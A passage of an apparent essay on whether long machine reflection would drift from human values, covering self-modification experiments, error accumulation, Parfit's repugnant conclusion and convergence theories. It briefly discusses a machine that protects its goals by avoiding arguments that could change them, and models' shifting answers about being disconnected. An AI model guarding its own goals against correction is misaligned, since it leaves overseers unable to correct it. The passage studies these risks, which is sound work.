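Herd found no study that directly tested how reasoning about goals affects them. The closest was *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, by Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024). They reasoned that an agent on a long task needs to be able to step back, dropping an approach that isn't working and reconsidering what it was for. But if the agent would reject its top-level goal on examining it, this skill could make it misaligned. They therefore tested whether models step back at the right time and whether models revise unstable preferences they notice in themselves.

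In one study of stepping back, researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solve quadratic equations by factoring, and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They cut off each written solution at various points and asked the model whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became much more likely to answer yes shortly before the point where it had switched. GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern. The equations weren't supposed to have simple factors, but both examples printed in the paper do (for instance, 2x² − 32x + 78 equals 2(x − 3)(x − 13)). Some of the switches may therefore have been unnecessary.

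To study preferences, Lucassen and colleagues asked the models to choose between pairs of cards in the game Dominion. Sometimes the choices formed a cycle, in which a model chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, across six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5 sometimes kept the cycle.

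Lucassen and colleagues conclude, from results they call very preliminary, that more capable models may be more likely to abandon unstable preferences. A Dominion player wants cards only as a means to winning, so removing a preference cycle corrects a mistake about strategy without changing the final goal. The test also doesn't show which preference GPT-4 would give up. As in Holton's example of conflicting desires, that choice can determine what the agent is left with.

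*When LLMs Modify Themselves* comes closer to testing reflection. Each model began with no standing instructions, wrote its own, tried them out in conversations, and then either revised them or said it was done. Some runs had no assigned goal. In others, the model was asked to make itself happier, or better in whatever sense it chose. The table shows how many of the three runs in each condition ended because the model said it was done. Most of the other runs stopped at a 20-round limit.

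| Model | No goal | Happier | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All six models were trained on a great deal of human writing, but they differed greatly in how often they rejected their own drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about 72 percent, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4o. The models also interpreted happiness differently. The Claude models mostly wrote about curiosity, honesty and clarity, while GPT-4o wrote about contentment and playfulness. In one run, GPT-4o had stopped describing itself as an AI by the tenth version. These differences are fairly good evidence for Herd's claim that a vague goal can be interpreted in many ways.

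The same experiment also supports the view that machine reflection would resemble human reflection, because honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the instructions of all six models. But it measured what the models wrote about themselves, not how they behaved, and most people would approve of honesty and curiosity without much reflection.

### Whether small differences grow

Even a model that reflected almost exactly as people do might end up with very different values if small differences grew with each revision. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* predicts this. Its main example is curiosity, which helps an agent find useful information and which people have come to value for its own sake. An AI might have a similar impulse but no fondness for it, notice that it could calculate directly which information was worth having, and remove the impulse. Later revisions would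 then start from different values, because people would still be curious and the AI would not.

Small differences don't always grow, however. Suppose two agents' values differ by one unit on some scale. If each revision increases the difference by 5 percent, it will be about 130 units after 100 revisions. If each revision reduces it by 5 percent, it will be less than a hundredth of a unit. The curiosity example shows how a difference could grow, but it doesn't show that growth is more common than shrinkage.

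*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes programming agents that started with different values, such as openness or conservation. When the agents could revise their values in every round, the spread in their scores on a programming benchmark fell to about a third. The agents that started with openness did worse than before, and those that started with conservation did better. But agents can write equally good programs while valuing different things. The main experiments also used a single model, Claude Opus, so the agents probably shared a way of revising their values. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about differences in how minds revise themselves.

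Carlsmith replies to the broader argument that a powerful machine's motives must be exactly right. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. This AI could still behave honestly in every case that matters, just as two honest people may disagree about strange hypothetical lies and both be trustworthy at work. Carlsmith extends the point to reflection, where a machine might refine its concepts in a slightly inhuman way, which he calls "schmilosophy", and still act safely.

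His reply works best when the machine has a limited job. He compares recognizing an unfamiliar photograph of a cat with producing the most catlike image possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat is usually good enough for recognizing one, but a search for the most catlike image is likely to exploit the errors in that idea. Similarly, a machine that uses honesty to rule out lies can tolerate more error than one that reshapes the world to maximize some value.

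Carlsmith calls the generalization needed for an AI to act well through all future changes to its psychology "intimidatingly large", and recommends building systems that follow instructions instead. He doesn't claim that a machine with slightly wrong values could safely revise itself without limit, so he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares more about whether developers can make useful AI safe than about whether unlimited self-revision would be risky.

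### Where the two sides part

Both sides expect advanced machines to understand how people reflect. They disagree about whether a machine that has learned from familiar cases to reflect in human ways will keep doing so when its reasoning leads to unfamiliar ones. Carlsmith thinks it might, with careful training and testing. Herd thinks nobody can predict the result with any confidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the machine's reflection to take it in an alien direction.

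Carlsmith supports his view by pointing out that image classifiers recognize most new photographs of cats even though they don't process images as people do. This is reassuring about single decisions but less so about long reflection. A classifier's answer about one photograph doesn't affect its answer about the next. When a model reflects, each conclusion can change which question it considers next and what it accepts as a good answer, so an early departure from human reasoning could affect everything that follows.

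Carlsmith suggests letting models reflect, and perhaps modify themselves, in contained settings. To test whether their reflection resembles human reflection, researchers could show people individual steps from a long chain of reasoning, with enough context to follow them, and ask whether they would accept each one. If people accepted steps near the millionth word about as often as steps near the thousandth, the case for resemblance would be much stronger. If the acceptance rate fell steadily, the model would probably be losing human habits of reasoning, although some of the rejected steps might be good arguments that the readers hadn't had time to appreciate.

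## When long reasoning reaches conclusions people reject

A reader who rejects a step near the millionth word of a machine's reflection may have caught a mistake or missed an insight. We have no examples of such reflection yet, but there are human arguments whose conclusions most of us reject even though we accept each step. The best-known one takes only a few minutes to follow.

### The repugnant conclusion

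In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described the "repugnant conclusion". The conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit found this unacceptable, and many philosophers agree.

One argument for the Repugnant Conclusion uses numbers from a Pomona College course handout, *Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion* (2021). An excellent life scores 1.0, and any life that scores above zero is worth living.

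1. World A contains 100 people at 1.0.
2. World A+ contains the same 100 people and another 100 at 0.4. The extra people harm nobody and are glad to be alive, so A+ is no worse than A.
3. World B contains 200 people at 0.8. Compared with A+, total welfare rises from 140 to 160, the average rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and everyone is equal. So B is better than A+.
4. Therefore B is better than A.

The same steps then apply to B. Each round doubles the population and lowers the quality of life by a fifth. After 21 rounds there are about 210 million people with a quality of life of 0.009, and by the same reasoning their world is better than A.

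To avoid this result, a person has to reject step 2 or step 3, or deny that the comparisons can be chained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes what each choice commits her to. She could judge worlds by average welfare, which makes A+ worse than A. But then she would also have to judge a world with one person in constant torment as worse than a world with millions of people in very slightly milder torment.

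She could instead count a life as an improvement only if it is above some critical level, such as 0.5. Adding 100 people at 0.4 then counts as a loss of 10, while adding one tormented person at −1 counts as a loss of only 1.5. So it would be better to add the tormented person than the 100 people who are glad to be alive.

Parfit suggested that the best things in life might be worth more than any amount of lesser things. As the quality of life falls, people lose Mozart, then Haydn, then Venice, until only "muzak and potatoes" remain. His view seems attractive, but if days can get worse by tiny steps, it implies that some number of days of one quality must be better than any number of days that are only slightly worse.

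Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion provably requires giving up at least one other plausible principle. A machine that reasoned flawlessly about populations would therefore have to accept something most people find hard to believe. So people's rejection of a conclusion can't be enough to show that the machine made a mistake.

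### Why people refuse to follow an argument

Most people who hear Parfit's argument decide that one of the steps must be wrong, even if they can't tell which. This can be rational. Suppose a woman is 90 percent confident in each of three independent premises, and so 73 percent confident that all three are true. She gives the conclusion a 5 percent chance. Then she notices that the premises imply the conclusion, so they can't all be true if the conclusion is false. If she rules out that combination and scales up the probabilities of the remaining possibilities in proportion, her confidence in the conclusion rises to 16 percent, and her confidence that all three premises are true falls to 12 percent.

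If she had started with 30 percent confidence in the conclusion, she would have ended at 61 percent. The argument should change her confidence in either case, but how much depends on the weight her first reaction deserves as evidence. A tireless machine could do this calculation as well as a tired person, but it might give that reaction a different weight.

Late in his career, Parfit called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because a strong argument can't be dismissed merely by calling its conclusion implausible. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) quotes this with approval. Its 29 authors, mostly philosophers and economists, agree that implying the repugnant conclusion isn't enough reason to reject a theory, though they take no position on whether the conclusion is true. Their claim is compatible with the woman's calculation,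 as long as her reaction counts as some evidence but not as conclusive evidence.

People also distrust clever arguments in general. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, recalls a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander thinks most people are right to lack it. He found crank books on ancient history convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. If a person finds false arguments in some field as persuasive as true ones, the fact that an argument there persuades him is not evidence that it is true.

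Suppose he does better than that, and arguments persuade him 90 percent of the time when their conclusions are true and 30 percent of the time when they are false. If he gave a claim a 10 percent chance of being true, a persuasive argument should raise that to 25 percent, so he should still think the claim is probably false. A more capable machine might be better at spotting bad arguments. But when it reflects alone, it also writes the arguments, and the same ability could make its bad ones more persuasive.

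The third brake is that strange thoughts are hard to keep in mind. The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that anyone who remembers her past errors should lower her confidence in a judgement a little. Her estimate of her own reliability might also be wrong, so she should lower her confidence again, and so on until none remains. Hume thought that people keep their beliefs only because this reasoning becomes strained after a step or two and stops persuading them.

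If he was right, a machine that could follow the hundredth doubt as easily as the first would end up believing nothing. But his argument has a gap, because people can underestimate their own reliability as well as overestimate it. Someone who is 90 percent confident, and thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 85 or 95, should stay at 90.

Hume's doubts overwhelmed him for a while. In *Conclusion of this book*, he describes recovering by having dinner, playing backgammon and talking with his friends. After three or four hours, his speculations looked "cold, and strain'd, and ridiculous". He didn't claim that these diversions had refuted them. He also rejected a rule of ignoring elaborate reasoning, because the argument for the rule would itself be elaborate and the rule would put an end to science and philosophy. Once he tired of company, his curiosity about good and evil came back.

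A language model could get something similar by having a fresh copy, which hasn't read the long reasoning, judge the conclusion. The copy would notice if the conclusion looked bizarre, but it would also still have any prejudices the reasoning had overcome.

### How errors add up

The best defense of these brakes is that long arguments are fragile. A chain of 100 unchecked steps that are each 99 percent reliable has the same 37 percent chance of being sound throughout as the earlier chain of 1,000 steps at 99.9 percent, because both contain one mistake on average. Making each step ten times more reliable therefore lets a reasoner go only ten times as far at the same risk. (The conclusion might still be true if a step fails, but the argument would no longer be a reason to believe it.)

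Counting steps can exaggerate the risk of error in a long argument. The 21 rounds of Parfit's argument contain 42 comparisons. If each had an independent 99 percent chance of being right, there would be a 66 percent chance that all of them were. But the argument repeatedly uses the same two principles. If adding worthwhile lives is harmless in the first round, it is probably harmless in the tenth, unless something changes as the lives get worse. Most of the risk is therefore in the two principles, which a person can examine in an afternoon.

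Checking makes a large difference if the checks are independent. The table assumes 100 steps with a 1 percent error rate, and checks that each catch 90 percent of the errors they can detect.

| Checks on each step | Errors that remain | Chance that all 100 steps are sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 37% |
| One independent check | 0.1% | 90% |
| Two independent checks | 0.01% | 99% |
| Any number of checks, all blind to the same half of the errors | At least 0.5% | At most 61% |

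Hume observed that people trust reasoning more when it has been checked. Merchants rely on the structure of their accounts as well as the accountant's skill. A mathematician becomes more confident in a proof each time he goes over it, and more confident still when his friends approve it.

Moral premises are harder to check this way, and the lack of a proof checker for values is only part of the reason. A merchant can compare the books with the cash in the drawer, which doesn't depend on anyone's arithmetic. Someone who wants to check whether adding worthwhile lives can make a world worse has only her own intuitions and those of other people, many of whom learned theirs from the same culture. The last row of the table applies to a machine that checks its premises against its own reactions a thousand times.

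### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on how language models' mistakes change as they reason for longer. It divides a model's error into bias, which is the error in its average answer, and variance, which is the error from its answers scattering around that average. The paper's term for the share of error due to variance is error-incoherence. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the share is zero. If a model's code passes a test in half of its attempts, the average squared error is 0.5, of which 0.25 is bias squared and 0.25 is variance, so the share is 50 percent.

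The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on various combinations of science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. The models' mistakes were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

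The models determined how long they reasoned in these comparisons, and an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets on the science questions, accuracy improved, and the errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. So the study doesn't show that giving a model more time to reason makes its mistakes more erratic.

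A toy experiment gives cleaner evidence that errors can build up. The researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that approaches the lowest point of a function step by step. When the models continued from their own outputs, the share of error due to variance rose as they took more steps. Larger models got closer to the target, but bias fell faster than variance as model size increased.

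Measuring bias requires a right answer, so Hägele and colleagues' main results don't show whether long moral reasoning would go wrong in a consistent way. Researchers can still measure how much moral answers vary. On open-ended safety questions, answers generally varied more when the models reasoned longer. In one example, picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected almost every time it was asked.

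If a machine reasons at length about the same question 30 times and reaches 30 different conclusions, nobody should act on any one of them. But agreement among the 30 wouldn't show that they were right. In a test with o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number and left the bias unchanged. Averaging a machine's moral conclusions would likewise reduce its random mistakes but keep any prejudice that all the runs shared.

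### Conclusions that later generations accepted

The case against restraining reasoning when people reject its conclusions comes mainly from history. In 1688, four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned their fellow Quakers against slavery, appealing to the Golden Rule. The local meeting passed the petition to a higher one, which passed it to the yearly meeting, which declined to judge it. Philadelphia's Quakers didn't bar their members from owning slaves until 1776.

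Around 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that sex between men did no harm that could justify punishing it. It was a capital crime in England, and Bentham never published the essay, which was first printed in full in 1978. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he argued that the law should protect animals because they can suffer, whether or not they can reason or talk.

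Thomas Taylor's *Vindication of the Rights of Brutes* (1792) mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for the rights of women by suggesting that the same reasoning would give rights to animals. Animal rights seemed absurd at the time, and Taylor treated that conclusion as evidence against the premise that women have rights, just as people treat Parfit's conclusion as evidence against his premises.

These cases show that a strong sense of absurdity can be badly wrong. They give much less reason to trust a chain of a thousand steps, because the arguments were short. The Germantown petition fits on a couple of pages, and enslaved people hardly needed an argument to see that slavery was wrong. The Quakers who set the petition aside didn't need more time to follow it, but some of them owned slaves, and many others had neighbors who did.

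The list is also highly selective, since it contains only arguments that people came to accept. Bentham also proposed that families preserve their dead relatives as statues, and that a country gentleman might varnish them and alternate them with the trees along his drive. He had his own body preserved, but hardly anyone has followed his example. Other arguments were accepted for a time and did great harm. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization by eight votes to one, reasoning that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover it.

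Such a list can be misleading. Suppose that people in 1780 rejected 1,000 moral arguments as absurd, and that 20 of the arguments were right. If historians remember 18 of the 20 right arguments and 10 of the 980 wrong ones, then 64 percent of the remembered arguments were right, compared with 2 percent of all 1,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The famous cases show that some conclusions that seem absurd are correct, but they don't show that a new one is likely to be.

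### Telling insight from error

If a conclusion survives rephrasing, that may be a sign of insight. Testing for this would catch some mistakes, since even professional philosophers' verdicts depend on wording and order. In Parfit's case, Zuber and colleagues note that people may hear "barely worth living" as describing a bad life. A researcher could instead describe the same life as having slightly more good in it than bad, and say that the person living it is glad to have it. If most people then stopped objecting, they had probably been objecting to something Parfit didn't mean.

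Changing the structure of the case is a harder test. Some of the same authors argue that the average view leads to a similarly repugnant conclusion when the world contains people whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose 100 people in the past had terrible lives at −1. Adding one excellent life at 1.0 raises the average to about −0.98, but adding 10,000 lives at 0.01 raises it to zero. The average view therefore favors the 10,000 barely worthwhile lives. This suggests that the problem doesn't come from the way Parfit set up his example. Still, a deep prejudice would survive such a change as easily as a truth would, so passing this test is only weak evidence of insight.

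Agreement among reasoners is stronger evidence when they reason independently. Suppose ten people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they reason independently and all agree, the odds that they are right are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. If they are effectively ten copies of one person, the odds are still 1.5 to 1. Copies of one model are close to the second case. Models from different companies should be more independent, but Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

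Whether agreement is independent also depends on who is asked. Eight of nine judges agreed about sterilization, but none of them was at risk of being sterilized. Agreement counts for more when it comes from people who would lose by a conclusion than from people who would gain. The Germantown petition does well by this standard, since its signers had little to gain and the people with the most at stake would have agreed with it.

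An insight should also come with an explanation of why people missed it. For slavery the explanation is easy, because many people profited from it. For the repugnant conclusion, Zuber and colleagues list several possible explanations. People can't grasp very large numbers intuitively, they are bad at adding up many small amounts, and they may unconsciously picture themselves in each population and prefer the one with better lives.

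Such explanations are easy to invent, and they can cast doubt on people's acceptance of an argument's steps as well as their rejection of its conclusion. Perhaps people accept step 2 of Parfit's argument only because they picture themselves among the extra people and would like to exist. A good explanation should therefore predict something else that researchers can check. For example, if people object because they handle large numbers badly, they should object less to versions of the argument with small populations, and those who handle large numbers well should object less to the original.

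*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) provides a little evidence about how reflection affects these judgments. When people compared populations, their preference for greater total welfare grew stronger if the researchers prompted them to reflect. The paper reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in all. Caring about total welfare leads to the repugnant conclusion, so the result gives some support to the view that first reactions exaggerate the case against it. But a stronger preference for total welfare falls far short of preferring 210 million barely worthwhile lives to 100 excellent ones.

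A machine that reached a strange conclusion after a million words could also try to shorten the argument. If it used most of those words to search, the argument it found may fit on a page, as the abolitionists' did, and people could examine its premises directly. If the conclusion needs thousands of separate steps, the reliability calculation applies, and people would be right to give it little weight until someone has checked the steps independently.

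How much checking is enough depends on what the machine would do with the conclusion. Hume thought errors in philosophy were "only ridiculous", because philosophers' conclusions seldom change how anyone lives. He allowed for exceptions such as the Cynics, whose reasoning led them to behave very oddly. A machine that decided fish matter as much as people could publish its argument at little risk, even if the argument was mistaken. If it had the power to close the world's fisheries, the same mistake could leave millions of people without food.

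## Whether reflection converges if it goes on long enough

Suppose one machine concludes after a million words of reasoning that fish matter as much as people, and another, equally careful machine concludes that fish hardly matter at all. If both kept thinking, they might eventually agree or move further apart. The comparison between people and machines depends heavily on which would happen. If all careful reflection ends in the same place, longer reasoning only brings a machine sooner to where people are already heading, but if it doesn't, longer reasoning magnifies differences.

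A machine's views about values could stop changing after long reflection and still differ from everyone else's, so their stability wouldn't show that every careful thinker would reach them.

### Reflective equilibrium

The standard account of where moral reflection settles began as an account of logic. Nelson Goodman proposed that we should change a rule of inference when it permits a step we can't accept, and reject a step when it breaks a rule we won't change. Rawls applied the same method to justice. The process ends in reflective equilibrium, when our principles and judgments no longer give us reason to revise either. Someone who thinks all pain matters equally but sees nothing wrong with fishing for sport hasn't reached it, unless she also thinks fish feel no pain. Narrow reflective equilibrium involves only her principles and judgments about cases, while the wide version also includes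 everything else she believes, such as what she knows about the nervous systems of fish.

Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that the method works only in a narrow range of subjects. Grammar is the clearest example. A linguist collects native speakers' judgments about sentences, writes rules that fit most of them, and resolves the remaining conflicts by either correcting the rule or overruling the speaker. This is sensible because speakers have to know their language to communicate, so they can't nearly all be wrong about it. Ethics seems to offer no such guarantee, since a whole society could be wrong about slavery.

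Critics also complain that the method is conservative because it starts from what a person already believes. Millgram suggests treating equilibrium as a signal to try unfamiliar and critical views, rather than as proof that one's own views are justified. A machine that followed this advice would take a settled view as a reason to keep thinking.

### Three claims that can't all be true

Path dependence means that the end point of reflection depends on where it starts and the order in which a person takes up questions. Imagine a woman who finds each of these claims plausible:

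- A: It is all right to raise a pig well and kill it painlessly for food.
- B: It would be wrong to do this to a human being with the mental abilities of a pig.
- C: How we may treat a being depends only on its mental abilities, not on its species.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Suppose she examines them one at a time and judges each by the other two. If she starts with A, she notices that B and C imply it is false, so she gives it up. B and C are compatible, so no conflict remains. If she reconsiders A a year later, B and C still count against it.

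| Claim she examines first and gives up | Claims she keeps | Where she ends up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | B and C | Killing the pig is wrong too |
| B | A and C | Killing the human being would be all right too |
| C | A and B | Species matters in itself |

Another million words of the same kind of thinking wouldn't move her from any of these positions. Holton's example of conflicting desires is similar.

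A machine could avoid this problem by looking at all three claims together and giving up the one it finds least plausible. The order would no longer matter, but its initial confidence in each claim still would. A pig farmer and an animal rights campaigner could both follow this procedure perfectly and give up different claims.

Longer reflection may uncover more conflicts of this kind. Suppose two reasoners resolve each conflict the same way 95 percent of the time, independently of how they resolved the others. The chance that they agree about all n conflicts is 0.95^n, which is 36 percent for 20 conflicts and 0.6 percent for 100. They would still agree about roughly 95 of the 100, which might be enough for most purposes unless they disagreed about something as important as whether fish matter morally.

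The calculation leaves out the connections between moral questions, which are the main reason to hope that reflection converges. Someone who gives up B may later notice that she has also lost her reason for protecting people with severe dementia, and go back to B. Enough connections like this might bring most reasoners back to the same few positions. But they might also entrench an early choice, because each belief someone revises to fit that choice becomes another reason to keep it. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

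### What a better-informed self would want

Several philosophers have tried to define right or good by what people would value or approve of once they had finished reflecting. Idealised values are the values someone would hold after reflecting under better conditions, such as full information and unlimited time. In 1952, Roderick Firth suggested, roughly, that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person.

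Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) applies a similar test to desires. A desire is rational if it would survive what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind. A hoarder who grew up poor, for example, might lose the desire for more money if he often pictured how safe he now is.

Peter Railton (1986) proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of him would want him to want in his actual situation. Railton's example is Lonnie, a sick traveler who craves milk without realizing he is dehydrated. A better-informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear liquids, which would help him more than milk.

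These theories offer little guidance on how long reflection should take, because they describe a person who already has all the information. They would support convergence if full information led everyone to the same values, or at least led each person to one definite set. David Velleman (1988) objected that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they picture them. A woman who reads slaughterhouse statistics and a woman who watches a film of the same animals might have the same information but want different things, and full information doesn't determine which presentation to use.

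David Sobel (1994) argued that nobody could fairly compare all the lives open to her, because some experiences get in the way of others. Someone who knows what modern cities offer can't experience an Amish life the way a person who has never known anything else does. If she tries the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones, so the order matters. Sobel still thinks that what is good for us depends on our idealised attitudes, but he doubts that everyone's would converge.

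Connie Rosati (1995) questioned whether a person's informed self would have any authority over her. A self that knew from the inside what every possible life was like would be so different from her that she could reasonably ask why its preferences should count for her. David Enoch (2005) asked why we should idealise at all. We trust a person with a good watch about the time because the watch tracks something that doesn't depend on her. If value depends entirely on our attitudes, a defender of idealised values needs some other reason to prefer informed attitudes to ordinary ones.

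Velleman's and Sobel's objections matter more for predicting what a machine would conclude, because they suggest that even complete reflection could lead to different conclusions. Rosati's and Enoch's objections would matter even if everyone agreed in the end.

### Choosing how to reflect

Carlsmith develops these worries in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), although his best guess had been that idealised attitudes determine what a person should value. He imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If she read it, she would think it had opened her eyes, but now it looks to her like brainwashing. She has to decide whether her idealised self would have read it, and she can't settle that from the facts about the novel.

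A person choosing how to reflect on her values could look for a procedure that is best regardless of her attitudes, but even full information would not settle how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition. She could use the procedure she now favors, but she may be torn between several, and she would have no way to find out that her favorite was a mistake. Or she could use the procedure that her idealized self would choose, but this is circular. That test is also too easy to pass, since a person brainwashed into valuing only paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing. Different procedures can give different results, and she has to use her own values to choose among them.

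Any fixed length of reflection looks arbitrary if more thought might correct a mistake. Carlsmith considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with more copies checking every step. He then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

Longer reflection also makes the adviser stranger. In another of his examples, a version of Carlsmith with a brain the size of a galaxy recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of light instead of happy puppies, for reasons the present Carlsmith couldn't understand. Carlsmith can't tell whether the larger mind has seen something precious or gone wrong, and he suspects there may be no answer.

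He still thinks some values can be ruled out. Very few of his plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so they could agree to reject that while disagreeing about what would be best. Where they disagree, he thinks people have to choose what to value rather than discover it. This is persuasive if no moral facts exist independently of people's attitudes. If such facts do exist, the best procedure is the one most likely to find them, even if nobody knows which one that is.

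### If there are moral facts

Moral realism, as used here, is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Anti-realists deny this. The table shows what the main positions suggest about two very able reasoners who start with different values and reflect for a long time.

| Position | Their moral beliefs | Their conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realism, and seeing a moral truth moves an agent to act on it | Probably converge | Probably converges |
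| Realism, but seeing a moral truth need not move an agent | Probably converge | May stay different |
| Anti-realism | Depend on where they started | May stay different |

The first two rows assume that the reasoners can discover the moral facts, which realism alone doesn't guarantee.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives an unusually detailed argument that able machines would tend to become ethical. The argument fits well with realism but relies mainly on coherence. Petersen starts from the point that nobody can fully write a complicated goal into a machine. Even a machine built to make paperclips would have to work out whether staples count, and whether clips too flimsy to hold paper do. So the machine has to learn its final goal. But learning seems to require a standard, and that standard would then be the real final goal.

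Petersen's solution is to use coherence among all the machine's beliefs and goals as the standard, since coherence is too formal to be a goal itself. He then argues as follows:

1. A machine that can copy itself will see no sharp line between its future self and its descendants.
2. For the same reason, it will see no sharp line between its own goals and those of the people who made it.
3. Those people's goals are in turn connected with everyone else's.
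4. So it will look for a goal that fits with everyone's, which is more or less what ethical reasoning does.

The second step is the weakest. A machine could know exactly what its designers wanted, and even that no sharp boundary separates it from them, without giving their wishes any weight. The fourth step assumes that coherence leads to one result, but the three claims about the pig can be made coherent in three ways. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible, and he agrees that coherence alone may not be enough. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely, such as producing clips of one exact alloy and shape. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. That seems high for an argument with so many steps, but it is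 far from a confident prediction of convergence. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, still lists the missing standard as the first of three philosophical problems for teaching values to machines.

Other writers accept that there may be moral truths but doubt that knowing them would change what a machine does. In reply to a related argument, Bostrom says that an agent could be excellent at choosing means to its ends yet lack the sensitivity to "objective reason" that full rationality might require. Dung says that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to show that moral knowledge constrains an agent's final goals. People often seem to be counterexamples to that claim, since many believe they should give more to charity and don't.

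Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that people could fail to agree even if moral beliefs always motivated those who held them. Someone who expects an argument to persuade her to give away her money has a reason not to listen to it. A machine that protects its goals would have the same reason to avoid arguments that might change them, however long it could reflect.

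Anti-realists usually expect less agreement. Forethought gives the example of two people who both become classical utilitarians and so want the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering. They still have to decide which experiences are happiest, including experiences nobody has had yet, and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. If no fact settles these questions, there is little reason to expect the two to reach the same answers by reflecting separately. They could disagree almost completely about what to build even though both are classical utilitarians.

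### Arguments that undermine values

Long reflection may lead a machine to arguments that weaken its confidence in its values without giving it new values. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that natural selection shaped our values without regard to whether they were true. It borrows the example of a man who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave him a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief might still be true, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it.

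Evolutionary debunking arguments could help reasoners converge. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains away our concern for ourselves but not the principle of universal benevolence. If they are right, people with different selfish or tribal values might all give those up and keep the same impartial one. But a more ambitious version applies to every value, which would leave nothing to converge on. Sharon Street responds by making moral truth depend on what would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of a creature's own starting attitudes. On her view, creatures with a different evolutionary history could reflect perfectly and arrive at different moral truths.

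A machine could apply the argument to itself, since people shaped its values and evolution shaped theirs. Dale and Saad note that the argument needn't be sound to change the machine's behavior. They also warn that a machine might keep acceptable values after any single argument but lose them after a series, especially if it could choose which arguments to look for. A machine that reflected for a million words would have far more opportunities to look for them than one that stopped after a thousand.

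Dale and Saad therefore recommend building machines that err toward changing their values too little, while letting people correct them. A safe and powerful machine could become dangerous by accepting one bad argument, whereas people can later make many of the improvements it missed. They also suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. This protects people only while the members disagree about bad arguments. If long reflection led all of them to accept the same bad argument, the parliament would approve acting on it.

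### Plans that depend on long reflection

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It should then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the idea as superimposing humanity's possible reflective equilibria and looking for the most coherent support among them. The plan needs a good deal of overlap between people's extrapolated wishes, though not complete agreement.

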